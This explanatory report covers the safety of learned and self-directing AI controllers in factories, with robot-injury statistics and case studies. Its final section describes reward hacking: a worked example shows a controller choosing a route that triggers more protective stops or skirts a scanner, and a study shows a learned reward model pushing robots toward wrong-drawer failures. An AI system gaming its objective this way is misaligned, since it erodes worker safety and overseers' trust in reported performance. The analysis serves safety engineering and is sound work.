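# Safety of autonomous, self-directing AI systems in manufacturing

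## What counts as self-directing AI in a factory?

Self-directing AI in manufacturing is software that uses data to choose some of a machine's actions, each of which an engineer would once have written down. It can steer a robot arm, set the valves of a chemical process or plan a day's production. Factory automation is much older. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) dates the first machining systems that could switch between products to the late 1960s, and the arrival of deep learning (neural networks with many layers, fitted to large data sets) to about 2014. Much of the work it lists for deep learning is monitoring and planning, such as product inspection, fault prediction and scheduling. A mistake in these tasks usually leads to scrap or lost hours. The danger to workers is more direct when a model's output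 moves something heavy, hot or under pressure.

Vendors use the word "autonomous" loosely. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, defines its "autonomous control AI" as AI that works out the best control method independently and can handle, to a certain extent, situations it has not met before. This definition does not require the system to keep learning after installation. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (Tan and Hoffmann, 2026), a paper from the research arm of the engineering company ABB, defines "embodied AI" (AI built into robots and vehicles) as able to learn from its interactions with its surroundings. A buyer cannot tell from either term whether a machine still behaves as it did when it was tested.

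### Four steps of autonomy

The lowest level of self-direction is a fixed program. According to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, a trained worker usually teaches the robot its task with a portable control unit called a teach pendant. A welding arm programmed this way repeats the same path all day. OSHA calls such movement predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. It adds that programs are often complex and that some movements happen so rarely that workers may not expect them, so a robot can surprise workers even without AI.

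A frozen model is one step up. It is a learned controller, which drives a machine by rules fitted to data rather than written by an engineer, and its parameters, the numbers set by training, no longer change in use. Its actions still vary with its sensor readings, and an unusual reading can produce an action that nobody has seen. But engineers can test the exact version that will still be running next month. One factory example is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, where a controller trained on a simulator has set two valves since 2022.

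Online learning means that the parameters change while the system is in use, from the data it meets there. A test result then describes a model that may no longer exist a week later. The nearest factory example is a pilot by the Shanghai robot company AgiBot, whose robots learned assembly tasks on a production line. (The EU's Machinery Regulation speaks of "self-evolving behaviour" and leaves the term undefined.)

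At the top is the AI agent, a system built on a language model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools. Burn, Short and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative and Industrial Robotics*, work through the case of a robot that takes apart used electric-car batteries, which differ in shape, fastening and remaining charge. Their design runs as follows:

1. A planning layer receives the work order.
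2. It fetches the data on this particular battery.
3. A language model splits the job into smaller actions.
4. The system picks a learned skill for each action.
5. A digital twin, a simulation of the cell and the battery, checks paths and forces.
6. Conventional controllers execute the plans that pass.
7. Separate safety software watches force and collision risk during the work.
8. Logs go into storage for tracing faults and improving later models.

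Burn and colleagues present this as a conceptual framework and have not yet built and tested it as a whole. They judge that large pretrained models are still hard to validate for directly controlling safety-critical movement, and that for now their practical use is in planning and supervision.

The ladder mixes two properties: whether the parameters change (online learning) and who sets the steps (agency). An agent can run on a frozen language model and still produce a new plan for every battery, so freezing the model does not guarantee that a given sequence of actions has occurred at the plant before.

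### The layers of plant control

Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as distinct from office systems. Engineers commonly draw it as a stack called the Purdue Model, with the physical process at the bottom and business software at the top. Joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), uses this model to sort AI applications. A simplified version for a factory follows.

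| Layer | Its job | Where AI sits |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Measure position, distance or temperature; move motors and valves | Learned vision that finds or inspects parts |
| Programmable logic controller | A rugged computer that reads inputs, applies written logic and sets outputs many times a second | Often nowhere; small models can run on it or on a PC beside it |
| Robot controller | Turns a task into joint movements | A learned policy that supplies the target positions |
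| Safety controller | Watches gates, scanners and speeds, and stops the machine | By convention, nowhere |
| Supervisory control | Runs a whole process and shows it to operators | Learned controllers that set valves; assistants that advise operators |
| Production software | Handles orders, schedules and maintenance | Forecasting, scheduling and AI agents |

Models in the lower layers have to run on modest hardware. Tan and Hoffmann describe companies installing them on low-power industrial PCs, called edge devices, and even on the controllers themselves. At the robot layer, a common form is the vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. According to the trade publication TechInformed,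 the agencies see new risks particularly where a model connects to sensors, control logic or safety functions.

In a conventional design, the safety controller is separate from the program that controls the robot. It has its own inputs, such as a floor-level laser scanner or a gate switch, and can cut power to the drives regardless of what the program commands. If a learned policy commands a fast swing while the gate is open, a circuit that contains no learned policy stops the arm.

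### Hazard, risk and the safety function

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from risk, which combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The types of robot hazard OSHA lists include a robot striking a worker or trapping a limb, a gripper dropping a part in mid-swing, and a hydraulic line bursting. OSHA warns that even a harmless-looking robot with a payload of about 3 kilograms can be used in a very dangerous application. Such an arm poses little risk when it moves foam inserts behind a fence, but much more when it holds a blade at a shared bench.

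A safety function is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The standard example is stopping a robot when a person enters its area. This automatic halt is called a protective stop, and work can resume after it. An emergency stop, by contrast, is triggered by hand. Most of what a factory robot does lies outside any safety function. Misreading a label spoils a product, whereas a scanner's failure to detect a person's leg can lead to the loss of that leg. The success rates that vendors publish cover misread labels and dropped parts but don't measure injuries.

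### A learned controller at a chemical plant

The best-documented learned controller in direct charge of a plant process runs at ENEOS Materials' works in Yokkaichi, which purifies butadiene, a raw material of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global trade article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes them adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. The two usual automatic methods had not worked for this task. Proportional-integral-derivative control corrects a valve according to the size, duration and rate of change of an error, and advanced process control coordinates several variables at once.

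The replacement is an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed jointly. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and shifts towards actions that earn more. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, calls reward design the key to the method. In Yokogawa's account, he credits the controller's reliability to the process knowledge that went into it.

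ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura told Yokogawa's 2026 users' conference, according to Control Global, that the team built a simulator from plant data and did all the model's trial-and-error training there, off the plant. Engineers then examined the model's behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain an action or see the energy saving. For six months, operators read the model's suggestions and entered the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. The model then took control of the valves, and from 17 January to 21 February 2022 it ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or a batch outside specification. It has since been in routine use for more than four years, with steam use about 40% lower than under manual control.

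The system therefore adapts when people replace the whole model. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* mentions a new version that started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and that drew on plant data from ENEOS. The company's 2023 announcement seems to conflict with this, since it lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. Either way, the model appears to have stayed fixed between versions. Neither company says this directly, but the production team speak of building a new model and of going "right back to our current model" if it fails, which makes sense only if versions are separate and fixed.

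The limits are unusually clear for a commercial system. The model works within plus or minus 5% of the target level, and rules limit its actions. The existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe states) stay active, and operators can switch the model off and return to ordinary control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. During the first 35 days, several operators still phoned to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Engineers from both firms evaluated and refined each version, but the published accounts contain no information on who formally approves one. Those accounts all come from the seller, its customer or a sponsored article, so the reported record of four years without model-related problems has no independent confirmation.

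### Robots that go on learning

AgiBot's case is closer to online learning and much less well described. In November 2025 the company announced a pilot with Longcheer Technology, a contract manufacturer of phones and tablets. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) relays the company's claims that robots learn a new skill on the factory floor within tens of minutes, then reach stable deployment, and retrain when the product changes. KM Journal, citing the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, puts the learning time at ten minutes and adds that the learning needs no central server. This was a pilot in what AgiBot calls "near-production conditions", so the claims don't establish that the system works in regular production.

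AgiBot's claims describe short bouts of training with production in between. AgiBot also says the system compensates for shifts in part position, but a frozen model with a camera can do that too. The announcement does not specify what limits apply during training or who approves a newly learned skill before the line restarts.

By April 2026, AgiBot's G2 robots were working beside human operators on Longcheer's tablet line, loading tablets into test fixtures and removing them. AGIBOT (2026) reports a success rate above 99% and more than 140 hours of cumulative continuous operation, or about six days if the total is close to 140 hours. It credits simulation, reinforcement learning and "on-device intelligence", but does not specify whether the models change during production.

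The details of how robots learn online come from research, some of it by AgiBot's own staff, and none of the work described here took place on a production line. *SOP* (2026) set out the basic arrangement, in which a fleet of robots streams its experience to a cloud server and receives updated policies, the rules that turn what a robot observes into movement. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built on this with 16 two-armed robots and eight tasks, including restocking shop shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes.

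Their robots started from a pretrained vision-language-action model. During the online phase the part that interprets images and language stayed frozen, and only the module that generates movements changed. The server sent a new policy to all 16 robots every 50 training steps, over runs of four hours, and each robot picked it up between attempts at a task. Each update aims at the following target:

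π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

Here *s* is what the robot observes together with its instruction, and *a* is a short sequence of movements. π_β is the policy before reinforcement learning, and Q is a learned estimate of how well the movements will turn out. The update makes promising movements more likely, in proportion to how likely they were at the start. A large λ keeps the robot close to its original behaviour, and lowering λ gives Q more influence. This limits drift from the old policy, but it does not cap speed or force, and a movement that was rare at the start can become common if its Q value is high.

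The published algorithm has no approval step. A step counter triggers the release of each new policy, without a test or sign-off. People could take over a robot when they judged that it needed correcting, and their corrections went into the training data. The average score across the eight tasks reached 0.95. On the four long tasks, the online phase raised the average score from 0.79 to 0.91, so there is a real incentive to let robots learn in use.

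*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind, in which up to 96 AgiBot G2 robots practised tabletop tasks such as packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The software then searched the successful attempts for moments that resembled the run-up to a failure and trained more heavily on those moments. The success rate for packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, reducing failures from 25 to 2 over 120 test attempts.

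The experiment did not measure safety, but two details of its set-up affect it. Robots on the same task could be running different versions of the policy at the same time, so a worker who has learned how one robot moves may misjudge the one next to it. The robots also took their movement commands from cloud servers, and a local fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. After a robot restarted, a command computed earlier could arrive late and move it according to a state that no longer held. To prevent this, the designers made each restarted robot process discard commands addressed to its predecessor, a precaution that a robot with a frozen model on board does not need.

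### How common is online learning?

There seems to be no published count of how many AI systems in factories are frozen and how many keep learning. One certification company says nearly all are frozen, but that is a single firm's claim, and the better evidence is indirect. In January 2026, *SOP* described working systems for online learning across robot fleets as "largely unexplored" for vision-language-action models in the physical world. Four months later, Wang and colleagues said they believed their system was among the first to close the loop from deployment back to training for a general-purpose robot policy. Yokogawa says ENEOS's formal adoption of a reinforcement-learning controller in 2023 was a world first, even though that controller learned beforehand and away from the plant. If researchers and vendors still present such systems as firsts, they are unlikely to be common in ordinary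 factories.

Industrial customers and plant operators also have reasons to avoid a model that changes from day to day. Tan and Hoffmann note that customers expect hardware and software to run reliably and deterministically for five to ten years or more, and that operators will switch off a system the first time it produces false output they cannot explain. However, models fitted to one machine or factory often perform poorly on another, as Lee and colleagues point out, and training the model where it will be used is an obvious remedy.

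This is an inference, but most learned controllers on working lines are probably frozen, and those that do change probably do so mostly in steps, through a new version after a shutdown or a retraining when the product changes. The only public records so far of continuous updating, of the kind Wang and colleagues describe, come from experiments. That may change soon, since AGIBOT planned to have 100 robots deployed by the third quarter of 2026.

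## How have robots hurt workers so far?

Nearly all the evidence on robot injuries comes from machines that repeat programs written by people. In the United States, robots killed one or two workers a year on average between 1992 and 2017. In most of those cases, a stationary robot hit someone within its reach, often during repair or cleaning. Nonfatal injuries are far more common and mostly minor. Published counts do not separate out robots whose control systems are learned from data, so any conclusion about those robots from these figures is an inference.

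### Deaths in 1979, 1984 and 2015

The first known US death caused by a robot happened on 25 January 1979 at a Ford plant in Michigan. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that the automated inventory system had a fault, so Robert Williams, 25, climbed a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) adds that the robot kept working and nobody found him for another 30 minutes.

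Much more is known about a death in July 1984, because the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research agency for workplace safety, sent a team to the plant. *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a robot that took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and loaded them into a press, in a cycle of 27 steps lasting about a minute. An operator with 15 years' experience, who had just finished a week's training on the robot, went inside its safety rail while it was running, perhaps to blow scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel post. It stalled but kept pushing along its programmed path, pressing on his chest. His co-workers could not free him with the robot's teach pendant and had to fetch a second one from another robot.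 He died five days later.

The company had put up the post as a safety measure, to stop the arm from swinging too far, and neither the operator nor the managers had noticed that it created a place where the robot could trap someone. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the man's behaviour may have been the major factor, since the trainers and his co-workers had warned him to stay out. But the rail had gaps 32 and 19 inches wide (about 81 and 48 cm), so the switch on the gate could not protect someone who walked around it. The company later replaced the rail with a chain-link fence.

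Sanderson and colleagues compared this death with four in Japan. In all five, an experienced worker bypassed a safety measure and entered the robot's space to correct a problem, and the robot pushed him from behind against other equipment. Five cases are a small sample, and non-fatal injuries followed a different pattern. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) cites surveys in which unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2% of robot injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden. The largest share in both countries happened during programming or repair, when a worker has good reason to be near the machine.

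In 2015, a driverless forklift, a type of mobile robot, killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling company in Washington State. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) describes how the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm because something was in its path. Investigators believe that the coordinator then bent or knelt under the raised forks, where the sensors could not detect him, to pull away a piece of plastic. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted automatically and the forks came down on him. The manufacturer's instructions were to press the emergency stop before clearing an obstruction.

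The robot in 1984 was following its program, and the forklift restarted as its designers had intended. An engineer with the documentation could have predicted both movements, but they surprised the worker. A machine that is working as designed can still kill someone who misjudges what it will do next.

### Why one count gives 41 deaths and another 61

Layne, a NIOSH researcher, found 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles this census with the states from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. The census has no injury-source code that applies only to robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matches and kept the cases in which a robot had played a part.

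Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the 41 deaths (83%). In 32 deaths (78%), the robot touched the victim while moving under its own power, and 32 deaths happened in manufacturing. At least 24 victims (59%) died during maintenance of the robot. Records describe the task in 17 of those 24 cases, and in 12 of them it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. These can be short jobs that hold up production, which may explain why some workers did them without cutting the power.

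Maintenance is mentioned in the descriptions of 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones. This does not show that maintenance became more dangerous, because the descriptions also became more detailed. They include the type of robot for 53% of the earlier deaths and 91% of the later ones. Layne treats the figures drawn from these descriptions as minimums.

The number of deaths stayed fairly level, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Over almost the same period, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot probably fell, unless US factories had no part in that growth. This is an inference, because Layne did not calculate a rate.

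An earlier NIOSH figure was higher, at 61 deaths for 1992–2015 (Cheng, 2019, *Robotics Research and Applications for Occupational Safety and Health*). *OSHA in the age of robotics* (Paraventi, 2019) also describes that figure as the result of keyword searches in the same census. Layne's count is 20 lower even though it covers two more years, most likely because he manually checked the cases and removed those where "robot" appeared only in a description of the victim's usual job.

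A keyword search of accident records can return cases that have little to do with robots. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" has 20 entries from January 2019 to February 2024, including one for a worker who died of natural causes and another for a worker who lost a finger while taking a tyre off its rim.

NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* now lists 41 robot-related deaths. That count may be too low, because Layne's search terms did not include "manipulator" or "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot), and he believes he missed some cases.

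### Injuries that workers survive

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched OSHA's Severe Injury Reports for 2015–2022 and found 77 robot-related accidents. Stationary robots caused 54 of these, which led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. They call for guards and for collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs, since a system that recognises only a whole person could miss a hand reaching into a gripper.

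Mobile robots account for 30% of these accidents, compared with 17% of the deaths in Layne's study. This may be because these accidents happened later, when factories and warehouses had more mobile robots, or because mobile robots injure people more often than they kill them, but the two data sets are too different to determine the reason.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection of cases. It uses the records of Ohio's public insurer, which covers about two thirds of the state's workers. A keyword search produced 2,399 possible claims, and 1,076 remained after three reviewers read each one and rated how certain it was that a robot had been involved.

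| Study | Records | Period | Cases | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US census of workplace deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 1.6 |
| Sanders and colleagues | OSHA Severe Injury Reports | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 9.6 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 54 |

Most of the Ohio injuries were minor. In 85% of the claims, the insurer paid only for medical care, and the worker missed no more than seven days of work. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Claims from six workers who could never return to any job made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

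"Robot-related" also has a wide meaning in this study. Contact with an object or equipment led to 58% of the claims, but that includes people who bumped into something. Equipment or objects caught or squeezed the worker in 13% of all claims. Another 21% were strains and similar injuries, for example from lifting parts while loading a robot, and 11% were slips, trips and falls. A protective stop would prevent few of these strains and falls.

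At least 98 claims, or about 9%, came from temporary workers placed in factories by agencies. Suresh and colleagues point out that such workers often do not know the workplace well and may have had too little safety training.

Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Claims with eight or more days off work fell by 61%, and medical-only claims by 48%. In manufacturing, yearly claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues think new robot safety standards may have helped, and the timing fits. However, they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. Claims would also fall if fewer people worked in the insured factories or if large employers began to insure themselves. The pandemic also disrupted production in 2020, the last year of the data. The decline is encouraging, but it does not prove that the risk per hour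 of working beside a robot fell.

### Did three quarters of the claims involve collaborative robots?

Suresh and colleagues classify 815 of the 1,076 claims (75.7%) as involving robotic arms in collaborative applications, and their abstract places these in a shared workspace. The way the reviewers reached this figure does not support reading it as a count of claims involving modern robots designed to work next to people without a fence.

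The paper classified each accident as "collaborative", "autonomous or automatic" or "undetermined", based on a description of one to three sentences. It counted assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding as examples of collaborative applications. But its introduction lists spot welding and material handling among the earliest uses of industrial robots, long before collaborative models existed. A worker hurt while feeding parts to an ordinary welding robot could therefore fall into the collaborative group.

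The other classifications raise further doubts. The reviewers could confirm in only 336 claims that the robot had no cage. At least 479 of the 815 "collaborative" claims therefore involved a caged robot or one whose caging was unknown. In 19% of all claims, the robot had no power at the time. The study also begins in 2001, whereas Suresh and colleagues date the safety standards for collaborative applications to 2012 and 2016.

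A more cautious interpretation is that most of the injured people were doing a job that involved a robot, and few were passers-by. A factory manager cannot determine from this whether a collaborative arm is more dangerous than a fenced one. That would require knowing the model of each robot, whether it had a fence, and how many hours people spent beside each type.

### Do robots make work safer overall?

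Counts of robot injuries cannot show whether robots have made work safer overall, because they leave out the injuries that robots prevent. A robot that takes over a heavy lifting job may spare several people a back injury and break one person's arm, but only the broken arm is counted as a robot injury. In 1986, Sanderson and colleagues noted that the literature contained no data on how much safety improved when robots took over work from people.

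Economists have since compared workers who are more and less exposed to robots. In German evidence summarised by Suresh and colleagues, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) found that exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. Suresh and colleagues also cite research, including Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in which injury rates in developing countries rose during the first years of robot use and fell later as safety regulation took effect. These findings are compatible if the physical relief lasts and the new hazards are worst while people are still learning to manage them.

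Studies of this kind cover robots in general rather than a particular machine or control method. It is also hard to tell from them whether jobs became safer or there were just fewer of them. If a factory replaces 20 welders with robots and two technicians, it will probably have fewer burn injuries even if the technicians' work is more dangerous than the welders' was.

Evidence from individual workplaces suggests a benefit but has its own bias. Lowe, Hayden and colleagues reviewed 63 cases in which small manufacturers used automation to improve health and safety. *NIOSH Robotics Research in Other Industries* (Carr, 2023) links a set of 63 such cases, only 17 of which involved industrial robots, to a grant programme run by Ohio's workers' compensation insurer. Employers who receive a grant to remove a hazard are likely to choose a task where a robot will help, so their results are weak evidence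 of what happens when a company buys robots to increase output.

Robots could also reduce severe injuries while increasing minor ones. In Ohio both fell, but warehouses could plausibly be different. When mobile robots bring shelves to a worker, that person walks less and may meet fewer forklifts, which can kill. The same worker may then stand in one place and repeat the same reach more times an hour, and so suffer more strains. Total injuries could therefore rise even as severe ones fell. This is an argument about what could happen, not a measured result, but it is a good reason to report severe and minor injuries separately.

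NIOSH presentations have drawn a stronger conclusion than the figures support. Cheng said that traditional robots "have a good safety record" because the 61 deaths were under 1% of more than 190,000 fatal workplace injuries. The share is about 0.03%, but most of the workers counted in the larger number probably never worked near a robot, so the share doesn't measure the risk to those who did. Carr used the same heading four years later with the figure of 41 deaths.

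A useful rate would divide injuries by the hours that people spend within reach of a robot. Sanderson and colleagues quote the closest historical figure, which is one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977. That figure is nearly 50 years old and does not account for how many people worked around each robot.

NIOSH expected robot-related deaths to increase as companies bought more robots and new types, according to Paraventi, but there is no clear sign of an increase so far. Apart from the death from natural causes, OSHA's list contains eight fatal accidents in about five years, close to Layne's average of 1.6 a year. The comparison is rough because the list gives only short titles, and some, such as one about a death while lubricating machine rollers, don't show what part a robot played.

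### Learned controllers in the injury record

Investigators do not appear to have attributed any documented factory injury to a learned controller. Layne thought most of the 41 deaths involved traditional industrial robots, and none of the accidents described above depended on learned behaviour.

This absence is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, partly because injury data are published late. Layne's data end in 2017 and were published in 2023, and the Ohio data end in 2020 and were published in 2026. The ENEOS controller began operating its valves in January 2022, and AgiBot's pilot dates from November 2025. Of the three injury data sets, only the OSHA reports overlap with the ENEOS controller, and none reaches AgiBot's pilot. With similar delays, an injury in 2026 might not appear in a published count until between 2028 and 2032.

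Injury records would be unlikely to identify an accident caused by a robot's learned movement. Schoonover and colleagues explain that there are no standard codes for robot injuries and that injury databases contain little information about how each accident happened. Layne reported in 2023 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering a code for robots. Even with a code, the records wouldn't distinguish an accident caused by a learned movement from one caused by a programmed movement unless someone noted the difference in the description.

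Suresh and colleagues recommend that injury reports include the robot's model number. For a robot with a fixed program, this would help investigators find similar accidents. It would be less useful for a robot that learns, because two machines with the same model number can run different versions of a policy, as they did in AgiBot's fleet experiment. An investigator would also need the software version running at the time of the accident and a log of what the sensors detected.

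Many injuries never enter these databases. The Ohio records exclude most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and some workers do not file a claim because they fear retaliation or do not understand the system. Deaths are harder to miss, but at least one was overlooked. In March 1985 CDC described the 1984 accident as the first documented robot death in the United States, based on the information available to NIOSH, although Robert Williams had died in the same state more than six years before that report.

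## How can a learned controller act outside its intended scope?

A learned controller can leave its intended scope while every component works as designed. Its intended scope is the set of tasks, places, speeds, materials and people for which its makers designed and assessed it. Injury records contain no clear case of a learned controller hurting a factory worker, so the evidence comes from simulations, laboratory robots and a few industrial trials. It points to five mechanisms: inputs unlike the training data, an objective that omits something important, drift during online learning, a wrong judgement that a step has succeeded, and a misread instruction. All except drift can affect a frozen model, even on its first day of use.

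*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the difficulty to goals that people can define only partly. A supervisor who asks a new employee to clear a bench does not need to add that the soldering iron is hot, but a learned controller can rely only on its training data and its reward. The paper also distinguishes errors in a machine's model of its surroundings from decisions that would be undesirable even if that model were perfect. A better camera reduces the errors but does not improve those decisions.

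### Inputs unlike the training data

Nobody specifies what a learned controller should do between or beyond its training examples. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by a British safety consultancy for the UK's nuclear regulator, warns that the output of such models is often irregular. Engineers therefore cannot assume that good results at two test points imply a good result in between. Unexpected outputs are more likely on inputs that are rare in the training data, including those caused by another component failing. For example, a dirty lens or a worn gripper can take a controller outside its intended scope even though its task has not changed.

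Engineers can sometimes find the limits within which a learned controller works reliably. *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026) describes a robot that learned in simulation to mount terminals on a metal rail and then did so in 1,034 runs on real equipment. The experimenters shifted the rail by up to 5 mm and turned it by up to 8 degrees. Assembly stayed reliable up to 6 degrees and reached its limit at 8, well beyond typical industrial inaccuracies. Clutter, glare and unfamiliar parts are much harder to test this systematically than position and angle, which are easy to vary in steps.

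Clutter affected two policies in the Neuromeka cell, a factory installation that inserts and solders motor cables. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that an early policy that imitated demonstrations did not grasp motors robustly when several were in view, and that the policy for inserting cables was sensitive to distractions such as cables the cell had already soldered.

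The shape of the part matters too. In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a robot inserted square and round pieces into a board in 9 of 10 attempts but failed all 10 attempts with an oval piece. After three human corrections, the robot inserted the oval piece in 9 of 10 attempts. The robot's failures across the assembly task included hitting the board and choosing the wrong hole.

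A movement outside a controller's intended scope can look normal to an observer. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed a bottle from a simulated table, and the model still reached for the bottle's usual position and closed the gripper on air. On a real production line, a worker may have put a hand into the fixture because a part was missing. This can happen even with a model that is no longer learning, and further training on the new conditions is often the remedy.

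### An objective that leaves something out

If a reward depends on the number of parts but not on people's safety, a small gain in parts can outweigh a large loss of safety. Suppose a robot earns one point per part and can carry each part along route A or route B. Route B passes close to an aisle, where people trigger 10-second protective stops.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per part | 18 s | 16 s |
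| Protective stops per hour | 0 | 12 |
| Working time per hour | 3,600 s | 3,480 s |
| Parts per hour | 200 | 217.5 |

The learner picks route B because it yields 8.75% more parts. Nobody's safety depends on the protective stop on route A, but on route B the stop has to work 12 times an hour, or 48,000 times in a year of 4,000 working hours. If it failed once in 100,000 activations, there would be about one failure every two years. The learner's choice involves no malfunction and requires no intent. Production figures improve, and the only sign of the added risk is in the log of stops.

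The choice also depends on how quickly the robot restarts. If each stop lasted more than about 33 seconds, route A would produce more parts. An engineer who shortens the restart to raise output therefore increases the aisle route's advantage. Deducting 1.5 parts for every stop would give route A a slightly higher score, 200 against 199.5. But the controller could avoid this penalty by taking a path just outside the scanner's field, because the penalty depends on stops rather than closeness to people.

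This can happen even if the robot does not learn on the line. In a simulator without pedestrians, route B, the aisle route, never causes a stop and yields 225 parts an hour. A controller trained there and then frozen would take that route on the line from the start.

Experiments have measured similar gaps in real reward functions. Robot developers increasingly use a reward model, a second neural network that scores an attempt from camera images. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Each trained policy was tested in 512 simulated runs. Training raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% to 25.0%.

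They then ran the policies on a physical Franka Research 3 arm, with 120 trials for each condition and no further training:

| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Score from Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with images corrected | 18.3% | 10.8% |

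Wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled under the learned reward but stayed almost unchanged under a reward based on true completion. The difference was 14.2 points (95% interval about 4 to 25), so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain.

A developer could easily miss this, because the success rate rose and the reward model looked accurate. In simulation, Robometer scored a success higher than a failure about 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most failures in the test set were attempts that made no progress, which were easy to score correctly.

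The explanation follows from the same kind of update rule that AgiBot's researchers used for their fleet. Training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by exp(score / λ) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose, with invented scores, that a robot starts as follows:

- 17% successes, with a score of 0.7
- 14% wrong drawers, with a score of 0.6
- 69% feeble attempts, with a score of 0.1

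With λ = 0.5, the multipliers are about 4.1, 3.3 and 1.2. After rescaling, successes make up 35% of attempts, wrong drawers 23% and feeble attempts 42%. Wrong drawers become more common even though they score lower than successes, because the shares of both increase as the share of feeble attempts falls.

Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would go wrong. Training raised the share of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they predicted, and did not raise it in the other two. Their fix, shown in the last row of the table above, re-renders the camera images with any object not named in the instruction back in its original place, so that moving the wrong drawer earns no reward.

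A reward can also omit contact force. In *Learning to Leverage Compliance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Flexiv Rizon 10s arm to plug in aviation connectors. One version received a reward for finishing the task, minus a small penalty for time. A second version also lost reward when it kept pushing against resistance. The first succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and the second in 19.

The larger difference was in how long the robot kept pushing. In the worst tenth of attempts, exposure (sideways force multiplied by time) exceeded 41.9 newton-seconds without the penalties and 6.9 with them. Median peak forces were almost the same, at 3.4 and 3.3 newtons, so measuring peak force alone would not have revealed the difference. Adding a penalty does not always help, as a version with only one of the two contact penalties succeeded in just 12 of 20 trials.

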